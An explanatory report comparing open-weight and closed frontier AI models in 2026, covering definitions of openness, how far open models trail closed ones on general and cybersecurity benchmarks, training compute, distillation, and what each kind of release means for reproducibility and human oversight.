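# Open-weight and closed frontier AI models: performance, reproducibility, access and human oversight

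## What open and closed mean for an AI model

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, including its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and everybody else uses it through an app or a network connection. Both groups include systems that write software, analyse documents and carry out long tasks with little help, so a hospital or a ministry that wants to use AI can choose either kind. People who compare the two often grant that open-weight models perform worse, but argue that they make research easier to repeat, reach more users and allow more public scrutiny. There is more disagreement about whether publishing weights also helps people to supervise AI. Much of the disagreement arises because writers use the word "open" for very different kinds of release.

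### One request to a model

Suppose a nurse pastes a discharge letter into a chat app and asks for an explanation in plain English. The app sends the text to a data centre, where software splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns the tokens into numbers, and combines those numbers with the model's weights in a long series of multiplications and additions. The result is a probability for every possible next token. After "Your blood pressure was", the token "high" might get 0.6 and "normal" 0.2. The software picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

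This process, called inference, computes *p*(next token | text so far; *w*), where *w* is the weights. The weights stay the same however many letters the nurse pastes in.

Training produces *w*. The developer collects training data, mostly text in enormous quantities, and writes training code that runs the same calculation over it. The code compares each prediction with the token that comes next in the data and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Fine-tuning continues this procedure on a finished model with new data, which changes *w* and in effect makes a new model. The hospital might fine-tune a model on a few thousand of its own letters so that replies follow its house style.

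The nurse used an app, but the hospital's programmers could instead send ten thousand letters overnight through an API, an interface that lets programs send requests to a model running on someone else's computers. Either way, the letters go to the provider and the weights stay there. With an open-weight model, the hospital can run inference on its own machines, if they are big enough, and keep the letters in the building. Kimi K3, a Chinese model from mid-2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, and RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026) describes running it locally as impractical.

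### Degrees of openness

Access to an AI model can range from a chat window to a full release, with several steps in between. The researcher Irene Solaiman described such a scale in 2023, and Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) use two of its steps to define closed and open-weight models in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* Their closed model is Solaiman's "hosted access", in which users enter text and receive text but cannot see the procedure that produces it. Their open-weight model has downloadable weights, and its developer must also supply the tokenizer (the part that cuts text into tokens), a full account of the architecture, and enough code to obtain the whole probability distribution for any input.

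| Degree | What an outsider gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted app | Typed requests and finished replies | ChatGPT in a browser |
| API | Requests sent by programs, with control of some settings | Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 |
| Open weights | A copy to run, inspect and fine-tune | Kimi K3.1 Pro since November 2026 |
| Full release | The copy, the training code, and the training data or enough detail to rebuild an equivalent | OLMo, Pythia |

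Researchers call it black-box access when users can only send inputs and read outputs, and white-box access when they can also inspect and modify the weights and internal computations. Moving from an API to open weights changes black-box access to white-box access, which is why so much of the debate is about that step.

### Why "open-weight" is not "open source"

Newspapers and developers often call any downloadable model open source. The phrase has a settled meaning for ordinary software, which has source code that people write, read and change, but a model has no obvious counterpart to source code. According to the European Open Source AI Index, a site that compares models by openness, some people think the source of a language model is at least the code that trained it, while others consider the training data just as essential.

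The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published the Open Source AI Definition 1.0 to define open-source AI. It says that everyone must be free to use an open-source AI system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. Because people need the right materials to make changes, the developer must publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", all on approved terms. Data information is a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It must cover where the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it, and list any data that others can download or buy.

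A model can count as open source even if its developers don't release all of its training data. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* says developers must share the data that the law lets them share and describe the rest, such as medical records. Critics want all of the data released because they think anything less compromises reproducibility, transparency and security. The organisation replies that such a rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche of models built only on open data. This is a fair defence of the label's usefulness, but it doesn't fully answer the critics, because a description of the data will rarely show a researcher whether a particular exam question was in it.

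The Linux Foundation, which hosts many large open-source projects, backs a scheme that sorts model releases into three classes. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Haddad and colleagues, 2024) separates two properties that people often conflate when they call a model "open". Completeness is how much of the material behind a model the developer has released. Openness is whether the licences let anyone use, change and pass on that material. According to LF AI & Data's *The MOF in a Nutshell*, Class III requires the architecture, the weights and basic documentation. Class II adds the code for training, evaluating and running the model, plus key datasets. Class I, the most complete, requires the full scientific record, including the training data, the code that prepared it, and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). Every required component except the raw training data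 must carry an open licence, and a release that doesn't meet this requirement gets no class.

A model can meet one standard and fail the other. A diagnostic model trained on confidential patient records could satisfy the Open Source AI Definition if its developer described the records thoroughly and published everything else, but it could not reach Class I, which requires the datasets themselves. The Open Source AI Definition is pass or fail, and White and colleagues grade completeness only after a release has passed on licences, so neither standard is quite the "spectrum" that Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) take both to be in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Tse and colleagues are right, however, that most of the frontier models people call open source are only open-weight, because the release leaves out the training pipeline and the datasets. They have some standing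 to make this point, since the Chinese open-weight developer Z.AI wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI.

In August 2026, Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, checked sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). None came with the data information that the Open Source Initiative requires. That requirement comes from the Initiative's newer definition for AI, but beside the result Mozilla prints the ten points of the older definition for software, which has no clause on training data. The sample consists of prominent releases, so the result does not rule out fully open models elsewhere. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that published weights, data and training code, and when volunteers tried out the AI definition, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because of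 missing components, unsuitable legal terms or both.

The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* reports that five of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's data carry a licence the organisation has approved. It adds that this does not show that the models meet the organisation's definition of open source AI.

### Three hard cases

A developer may publish weights and restrict what people do with them. BLOOM, a multilingual model from the BigScience research collaboration, is the standard example. Some scholars class it as open, White and colleagues call it only "source-available" because its licence restricts use, and the Open Source Initiative's volunteers thought it would probably qualify as open source if its legal terms were changed. According to RedMonk, the Chinese company Alibaba released the version of Qwen 3.8-Max with 27 billion weights under Apache, a standard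 open-source licence, and the version with 2.4 trillion under terms that restrict commercial use. Amazon wrote its own licence for its new model, Ergo. All of these are open-weight models because anyone can download them, but a restrictive licence rules out the name "open source" however much else the developer publishes. Licences matter a great deal to companies' lawyers but do little to stop someone who intends to ignore them, and courts have not settled whether copyright applies to weights.

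A developer can present a model as open-weight before releasing its weights. On 23 October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of Kimi K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* presents it as an open-weight model, available that day in the company's apps and API, with weights to follow by 4 November. On 5 November TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the weights were on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Until they were released, a little under two weeks after the announcement, Kimi K3.1 Pro was a closed model.

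Delays between announcing a model and releasing its weights are normal, and some promised weights never arrive. RedMonk finds that Chinese developers usually take 10 to 14 days, while American developers have frequently taken a hundred or more, when they released weights at all. Meta never released the weights of its Llama model Behemoth. Mozilla's ranking has a separate category for "weights promised, not shipped". Measurements of how far open-weight models trail closed ones should likewise count from the day the weights can be downloaded, because counting from the announcement makes the lag look shorter than it is.

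A hosted model can also differ from the downloadable one. As Michaelov and colleagues describe, a company that serves a model may add a hidden system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's text), filters, web search and other tools. The nurse's letter could get one answer from a provider's app and another from a downloaded copy of the same weights. Sometimes the weights differ too. Meta's Muse Glimmer, announced for download, is a smaller model distilled from the closed Muse Spark, meaning that Meta trained it on Spark's outputs.

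A score applies only to the weights and set-up tested. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training before the open release. On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of tasks, and a version trained with that material solved 90.5%. Hosted and downloadable versions are therefore best treated as two systems until someone has shown that they behave alike. The same caution applies to league tables. Mozilla notes that the scores it reproduces for two leading closed models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's Sol, are for deployed systems with fallbacks, not for bare models.

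### The leading models of December 2026

The field changes monthly. In early December 2026 these are the models that matter most for the comparison:

| Developer | Country | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open |
| Z.AI | China | GLM 5.3 | Open |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.8-Max | Open |
| Amazon | United States | Ergo | Open |
| Thinking Machines | United States | Inkling 2 Small | Open |
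| Meta | United States | Muse Spark Open | Open |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Large 4 | Open |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed |
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed |
| Google | United States | Gemini 4 | Closed |

Ergo is the newest open-weight model listed here. Amazon (2026) released it on 1 December and compared it with most of the others and with four closed models: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, and the previous-generation Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. On a set of unpublished tasks from Amazon's own businesses, Ergo came first among the open-weight models and beat Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but finished well behind Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

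*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days and Ergo 177 days behind the closed frontier as of 3 December. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months for the first part of the year.

### The argument and the three kinds of oversight

The common case for open-weight models bundles together four claims that can be true or false separately:

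1. Open-weight models perform worse than the best closed models available at the same date.
2. Results obtained with open-weight models are easier for another team to reproduce.
3. Publishing weights lets more people use and adapt capable AI.
4. Publishing weights lets outsiders examine models, and their developers' statements about them, more thoroughly.

Showing that an open-weight model has caught up in coding weakens the first claim but not the other three. The claims also depend on different features of a release. Fixed weights are enough to rerun a test on the same model, but repeating the training requires the data and the code, which notable releases usually lack. A model that anyone may download widens access less if only a large data centre can run it.

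Only the fourth claim is about oversight, and it covers one of three kinds. In provider oversight, the company serving a model supervises how people use it, and can watch for abuse, refuse requests and close accounts. In outside scrutiny, researchers, auditors, governments and the public examine models and their developers. In operator oversight, the organisation that deploys an AI system supervises it while it runs, as when a hospital checks what its letter-writing system tells patients.

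The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights made the model easier for outsiders to study and harder for Moonshot to monitor. In October, when every request went to Moonshot's own service, the company could in principle notice a customer who was trying to break into other people's computers and cut that customer off. Security researchers outside the company could test the model only by sending it requests. Once the weights were on Hugging Face, researchers could trace the model's internal computations and fine-tune it to learn how easily its safeguards can be removed. Attackers could also download the model and use it out of Moonshot's sight, and the company has no way to recall the copies. Tse and colleagues list the wider pool of independent evaluators among the benefits of open weights and the developer's loss of visibility among the risks.

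The same release mostly shifts the work of oversight from the provider to the hospital. If the hospital runs the model itself, it can keep a complete record of requests and replies, keep the version fixed and switch the system off at any time. It also has to monitor the system's use, since no provider sees the requests.

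## How far open-weight models trail closed ones, and why

Open-weight models perform worse than the best closed ones. Researchers usually express the gap as the time since a closed model first matched the performance of today's best open-weight model. Estimates from 2026 range from two to ten months. Much of that variation comes from researchers' choices about which date to measure from, which tests to use and which closed models to count.

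### Two ways to count the days

For an open-weight model *m* with a test score of *S*(*m*),

lag at release = *t*(*m*) − *T*(*S*(*m*))

Here *t*(*m*) is the first day anyone could download the weights, and *T*(*s*) is the first day a publicly available closed model scored *s* or higher.

Raschka takes scores from the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, because it puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September 2026, and Moonshot AI published Kimi's weights on 4 November, so the lag at release was 64 days. By 3 December it was 93 days, although neither model had changed. The larger number is the lag on a given date *d*:

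lag on date *d* = *d* − *T*(best open-weight score available on *d*)

This lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, and then it drops. Measuring it only at release captures it at its lowest, which makes open-weight models look closer to closed ones than they are on average. If a new best open-weight model appeared every 100 days, and each was 64 days behind at release, the lag would rise from 64 to 164 days between releases and average 114 days.

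Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind closed models when its weights came out on 1 December. It scores 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached in June. On 3 December, Ergo was 84 days further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro, though it scored only 14 points lower. The top closed score rises in jumps, so a small difference between two open models' scores can mean a difference of months or none, depending on whether a closed release falls between them. Raschka's figures for earlier launches also vary: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026. Comparing only two launches can therefore show the lag growing or shrinking, depending on the pair.

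All of these figures are backward-looking. The commentator scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes them from the forward-looking gap, which is the time the trailing side will need to reach today's best score. A company deciding whether to wait for an open-weight model wants this second figure, but estimating it requires forecasting computing power, talent and how much AI will speed up research. Kimi's 93-day lag doesn't mean that an open-weight model will match Claude Fable 5.2, the December leader with 368 points, in another 93 days.

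### One scale for many tests

Any estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones depends on the scores used to measure the lag, and benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) go out of date quickly. Most current models get nearly full marks on a test that separated the models of 2023. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gets round this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which assigns a number to each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* compares this to chess, where players and puzzles can both have ratings.

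Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the formula. A model with capability *C*, taking a benchmark with difficulty *D* and slope *α*, should score

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

When *C* equals *D*, the model should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the score rises around that point. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML a slope of 0.08. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 25% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML.

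Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores it has collected, then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. This lets it compare two models that have never been run on the same test.

Epoch AI calculated that the best open-weight models trailed the closed leaders by an average of eight points from January to May 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. By its formula, a model four points above a benchmark's difficulty and one four points below it should score about 70% and 30% if scores rise with capability as steeply as on ARC-AGI, and 58% and 42% if they rise as gradually as on WeirdML.

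Open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months. For each day in the period, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which it would have matched the leading closed model. The test for a match was generous. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch refitted the index many times on resampled data and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the refits. When Epoch required a strictly higher estimate instead, the average gap rose to six months.

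In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with an interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months, and by seven points. This analysis averaged the lag across capability levels, while the later one averaged it across days. The later estimate of four months is well inside the older interval, so the two results together don't establish that the gap has widened.

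Averages also hide differences over time and between indexes. In the summer of 2024, Llama 3.1 405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, on the ECI, and closed models did not regain the lead until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. On Raschka's index, the same Llama model was 71 days behind at release.

A single scale rests on the assumption that models which are better at one thing are better at most others. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* questions this because some tests are trivial for people but hard for models, and it replaces the single capability number with four, one for each kind of skill. The single number works tolerably well for comparing language models with each other, but a four-month lag in general capability does not imply a four-month lag in every skill.

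### Public tests flatter open-weight models

A benchmark is public if anyone can read its questions and private if its owners keep them secret. Public questions can end up in training data by accident. A developer can also build practice tasks that closely resemble the test, which raises a model's score more than its underlying skill. Epoch AI thinks it plausible that open-weight developers do more of this, and gives it as one reason its estimate of a four-month lag may be too low.

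One analysis measured the lag on 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. It set thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and recorded how long after the first closed model the first open-weight model crossed each one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 crossed them on 20 January 2025, which counts as a gap of about 4.3 months for each threshold. Across roughly 110 such gaps, open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. On both, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and has grown since.

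Practising for the test would explain this, but other things push in the same direction:

- People who run private tests don't want to send their questions to the developer of the model, so they often use another company that hosts the same weights. A host with a faulty set-up lowers the score.
- Some private tests are less private for closed labs. OpenAI has had access to problems from the mathematics test FrontierMath, and testing closed models through their APIs has exposed some ARC-AGI questions to the companies that run them.
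- All three benchmarks that the analysis classed as reasoning tests were private, so some of the difference may come from the kind of task.

The top of the private range is therefore probably too high for a well-run copy of an open-weight model. But the private figure is still the better guide for someone with an unfamiliar task, because the developer won't have prepared the model for that task either.

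In the limited evidence from real work, closed models also lead by more than public scores suggest. Epoch gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own staff's jobs, such as designing graphics and drafting short research reports, with one attempt each and no human help. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that no model reliably met Epoch's standards. The closed models did best on well-defined work like coding and data analysis, and the open-weight models struggled even there. Eleven tasks is a small sample, and Epoch's work is not typical office work.

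Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) work at SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies chips and AI, and ran most of the benchmarks in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* themselves. They write that although Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on their composite, they still prefer Fable for daily work, partly because of the products Anthropic has built around the model but largely because benchmarks are a poor stand-in for work. Raschka's result also differs from theirs. His 95-day gap puts Kimi K3 level with closed models from the spring of 2026, before Fable 5 came out.

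### The gap differs by task

Some of the most careful measurements of the lag between open-weight and closed models come from computer security, because a model that is good at finding software flaws is useful to attackers as well as defenders. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on this work since 2023. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

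The range of 4 to 7 months comes from two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from problems a data analyst might manage to ones for people with ten years' experience in security. Z.AI's GLM 5.2, from June 2026, did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February, at all four levels of difficulty. The other kind is a simulated attack on a company's network. In the one AISI describes most fully, the model must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM 5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

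AISI can't tell whether GLM 5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or couldn't sustain a long plan. It treats this result as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has fewer long tests. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so their true lag may be slightly shorter. Still, the result fits Epoch's finding that, in office work too, open-weight models keep up on short tasks but fall behind on long ones.

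By October 2026 the best open-weight model for security work was GLM 5.3. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares it with closed models on a security version of the ECI, which Epoch first built from about fifteen benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that most of these benchmarks test whether a model can write an exploit, a working attack on a software flaw. GLM 5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Claude Mythos Preview, also from April, scored 165, and the leading models in October scored 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

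Epoch's estimated lag of 6 to 7 months and AISI's of 4 to 7 months are closer than they look, because the two organizations count from different dates. Epoch counted back from October, some time after Z.AI had introduced GLM 5.3, while AISI counts back from each open-weight model's release. Kimi's 93-day and 64-day figures differ for the same reason.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reported that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, and that neither completed the hardest one. Mythos 5 dates from June and Kimi's weights from November, so the lag is about five months. AISI concludes that the gap has stayed roughly the same since July.

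Which model appears to lead can depend on the benchmark. GLM 5.3 reportedly beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test built on real software flaws, but did worse than Western models on other security and coding benchmarks, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026).

There is less evidence outside security. Epoch AI tests visual and spatial reasoning with 60 photos from three assemblies of IKEA furniture. AI scores on this test rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models trailed by about seven months. The lag matters little for many jobs. If a year-old closed model could explain a discharge letter well enough, a hospital loses little by using an open-weight model of the same standard.

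### Models that outsiders cannot test

All of these estimates leave out models that developers have trained and not released. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Epoch AI can rate a model only if it has enough public test results, and it says closed labs sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. For example, its dataset lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased and gives it no ECI.

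Counting from release dates may hide several months of the lag. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it. They also suppose that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, about 114 days before it released Fable 5. If that is right, Ergo's weights came out about 289 days after Anthropic had trained a model at least as good, compared with the 175 days in Raschka's count.

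The sum isn't quite fair, because open-weight developers also test and polish their models before release. Comparing what each side has in house would require training dates for both, which developers seldom publish. Cloutier and colleagues discuss the delay in response to a different objection, that safety testing at Anthropic and OpenAI makes open-weight developers look faster than they are. They reply that long delays are nothing new. This reasonably defends their trend over time, but it doesn't make the hidden part of the gap any smaller.

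Limited releases also make the lag harder to measure. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted security teams in April 2026. Epoch's security index includes that model, but a count of publicly available models would leave it out. The public count is the right one for a hospital choosing a model. Someone who wants to know how far ahead the leading labs are has to treat every published lag as a minimum.

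### Why closed models stay ahead

The clearest cause is spending on computing power. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Z.AI, two Chinese developers of open-weight models, combined, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts OpenAI even further ahead. Most leading open-weight developers are Chinese, but most AI chips are outside China. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

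Epoch AI also estimates how much computation went into training individual models. The unit is FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations.

| Model | Released | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Open | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150.0 |
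| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

If the estimate for GPT-5 is right, OpenAI used about eleven times as much computation on it as Moonshot used on Kimi K2.5, which scored within two points of it less than six months later. Grok 4 took far more computation than either and scored below both. So a large amount of computation helps a lab reach a new level first, but a developer that arrives a few months later can get there with a fraction of it. This fits what happened in 2024, when the gap closed and Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model trained with a frontier level of computation, performed at the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on it, more than the 2.7 × 10²⁵ it estimates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

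Chinese models allow a rough check of whether publishing weights itself holds developers back, for example by costing them revenue. Alibaba offered Qwen 3.6 Plus only through an API in spring 2026, and it scored 149.1 on the ECI. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, with open weights, scored 151.6 three weeks later. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but there is no sign that Alibaba gained a lead by keeping its model closed. Epoch AI reports that Chinese models as a whole have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. Much of the lag between open and closed models looks like a lag between countries. Amazon's Ergo fits this explanation less well, because Amazon is American and has ample computing power but is still further behind than Moonshot.

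According to Cloutier and colleagues, trailing developers stay within months of the leaders because whenever one lab makes a research advance and jumps ahead, the others work out what it did and copy it. Their main example is reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. By mid-2024 every major lab was publishing research on using more computation per answer. OpenAI released o1-preview that September, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Published papers help followers catch up, and so does just knowing that an approach works, because they can then skip many of the failed experiments that the leader had to run.

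Distillation is a more direct kind of copying. A developer sends many prompts to a stronger model, the teacher, saves the replies, and then fine-tunes its own model, the student, to make those replies more probable. Written-out reasoning is especially valuable because the student learns how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. Distilling one's own model, as Meta did with Muse Glimmer, is not improper, but companies object when a competitor distills theirs. Google has complained that one actor prompted Gemini more than 100,000 times to extract its workings, according to Fast Company Middle East.

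A closed lab can respond by shutting suspicious accounts, limiting the number of requests, or returning a summary in place of the full reasoning. None of these fully prevents copying. High volume alone doesn't identify a copier, since the hospital that sends ten thousand letters overnight would pass Google's figure in under two weeks. A determined copier can also spread its prompts over many accounts. Hiding the reasoning also affects honest customers, who may want to check it.

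Developers can distil a stronger model only once it is on sale, so they cannot copy models that a lab keeps internal. This helps to explain why open-weight models can follow closely for years without taking the lead. The number of months distillation saves is harder to estimate, because developers that distil usually also copy published methods and do their own research at the same time.

The last cause is that some developers choose not to release the weights of their stronger models. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b two days before it launched GPT-5 as a closed model, and the two are nine points apart on the ECI. That gap comes from OpenAI's decision about what to release, not from a limit on what it could build. In April 2026 Meta kept Muse Spark behind an API. Muse Spark scored 155.1, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6 from two months earlier and well above Kimi K2.6. If Meta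 had published the weights, the lag that spring would have been noticeably shorter.

Developers can also add to the lag by delaying the release of weights. Z.AI did this with GLM 5.3 and gave safety as a reason. In *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI calls this the first public justification of its kind from a Chinese lab that they know of. If more developers do the same for models with dangerous skills, some of the lag will be due to caution.

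### Forecasts of convergence

The gap in general capability has not closed steadily since DeepSeek-R1. It has grown since January 2025 in the 17-benchmark analysis, Epoch's average lag rose from 3.5 months to four, and Raschka's lags show no clear trend. In security, the lag shrank between 2025 and mid-2026, then stopped shrinking. Many people expect the gap to keep closing. "I do think the moat is shrinking," Shayne Longpre, who researches AI policy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Fast Company Middle East.

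Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones halves with each era of language models. They identify three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measure how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that began each one. In the reasoning era this took 8.5 months, from o1-preview to an updated DeepSeek-R1 in May 2025. In the current era of agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

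That trend rests on only three points, and the last depends on which model is taken as the start of the era. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came out a few weeks after Opus 4.5 and scored higher on the same benchmarks, and open-weight models took six months to pass it. Measured that way, the lag fell from 8.5 months to 6, which is much less than a halving. Matching an era's first model is also easier than matching the frontier, which keeps advancing in the meantime. If the pattern continued for another era, open-weight models would match that era's first model in two and a half to three months, but nobody can check that until such a model arrives.

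In April 2026, Anthropic made a looser prediction that the hacking skills of Mythos Preview would spread to many other models. Five months later, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic judged that GLM 5.3 had similar strengths. This is weaker evidence than it could be, because Anthropic sells competing closed models and its forecast had no date. Epoch also scored GLM 5.3 five points below Mythos Preview. But AISI's December result, which put Kimi K3.1 Pro level with the later Mythos 5, largely supports the forecast.

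In July, AISI warned that its figure of 4 to 7 months did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring. This caution was sensible because a jump by a closed model widens the gap in points immediately, but increases the lag in months only later, and only if open-weight models take longer than usual to catch up. In this case, they took about as long as usual.

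In October 2025, Epoch AI thought the gap between open-weight and closed models probably looked larger than it was, because several new open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b, did not yet have enough test results and were likely to beat the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1. In the 2026 data, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8, below that version of R1 at 142.2, while Qwen3-235B, an Alibaba model from July 2025, scores 145.8. Epoch was wrong about gpt-oss-120b but right that the open-weight frontier had already moved, which is a reason to be wary of any lag calculated in the same month as the releases it covers.

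Claude Fable 5.2 was out by 11 November 2026, when Bogaart and colleagues reported its record ECI of 174. If open-weight models continue to trail closed ones at release by between 64 days, as Kimi did, and 175 days, as Ergo did, one will match Fable 5.2 between January and early May 2027.

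## Which results can be reproduced with open and with closed models

A researcher who uses an open-weight model is working with one that is a few months behind the best closed model. The usual argument for doing so is that other people can then repeat the work. Repeating it can mean getting the same output, word for word, from the same prompt. It can also mean getting the same finding, such as that a model translates 80% of programs correctly, even if individual answers differ. Or it can mean rebuilding the model from its training data and code.

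Published weights help most with repeating findings. A scientist who has asked a model a thousand questions can usually accept forty changed answers if the average stays the same. Weights also make it possible to get exact outputs again, but don't guarantee it. A hospital would want the exact output when investigating why its system told a patient to stop taking a drug. Weights help very little with rebuilding a model. Someone who suspects that a model saw the exam questions in training needs the training data, and ideally a second training run without those questions.

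### Three problems with closed models

Michaelov and colleagues describe three problems that make closed models a poor basis for scientific conclusions.

A closed model can change or disappear. A test result can help predict a model's future behaviour only if the name still refers to the same model. Providers update products under unchanged names, sometimes without announcing it. When Michaelov and colleagues wrote, GPT-4o came in three dated versions, and the default could move from one to the next. Researchers can request a dated version and report which one they used. But providers often retire old versions, and after that nobody outside the company can rerun the experiment.

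The credit assignment problem is that users see the behaviour of a whole product and can't tell how much of it comes from the language model. A model with a calculator does better at arithmetic than the same model alone, and a tester who sees only the answers may conclude that the model can do the arithmetic itself. Hidden instructions and filters cause the same confusion, as does the rule for choosing among probable tokens, which providers don't generally publish. If a provider kept its product fixed, researchers could still measure it and compare it with other products, but they couldn't say why one did better.

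The information restriction problem is that closed models return text, but many tests need the probabilities the model gives to possible words. A model can write that it is 90% sure of a diagnosis, but this figure may not match the probability it calculated. Probabilities also let researchers compare words the model might never write. In one test, Marissa forgets her pillow on a camping trip and fills an old sweater with something instead, and researchers check whether the model gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water". Text alone can't show this, because neither word has to be the model's top choice. Some APIs return probabilities for the words the model wrote, but Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 (2020) and Jurassic-1 (2021) that returns them for words the researcher chooses.

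How much these problems matter depends on what the researcher is trying to show. These are the verdicts of Michaelov and colleagues for each goal:

| Research goal | Is a closed model enough? | Are open weights enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that some system can do a task | Yes | Yes |
| Producing solutions that others can check | Yes | Yes |
| Measuring how a model behaves | Only if versions stay fixed | Yes |
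| Comparing models | Only if versions stay fixed and the model can be separated from the product | Yes |
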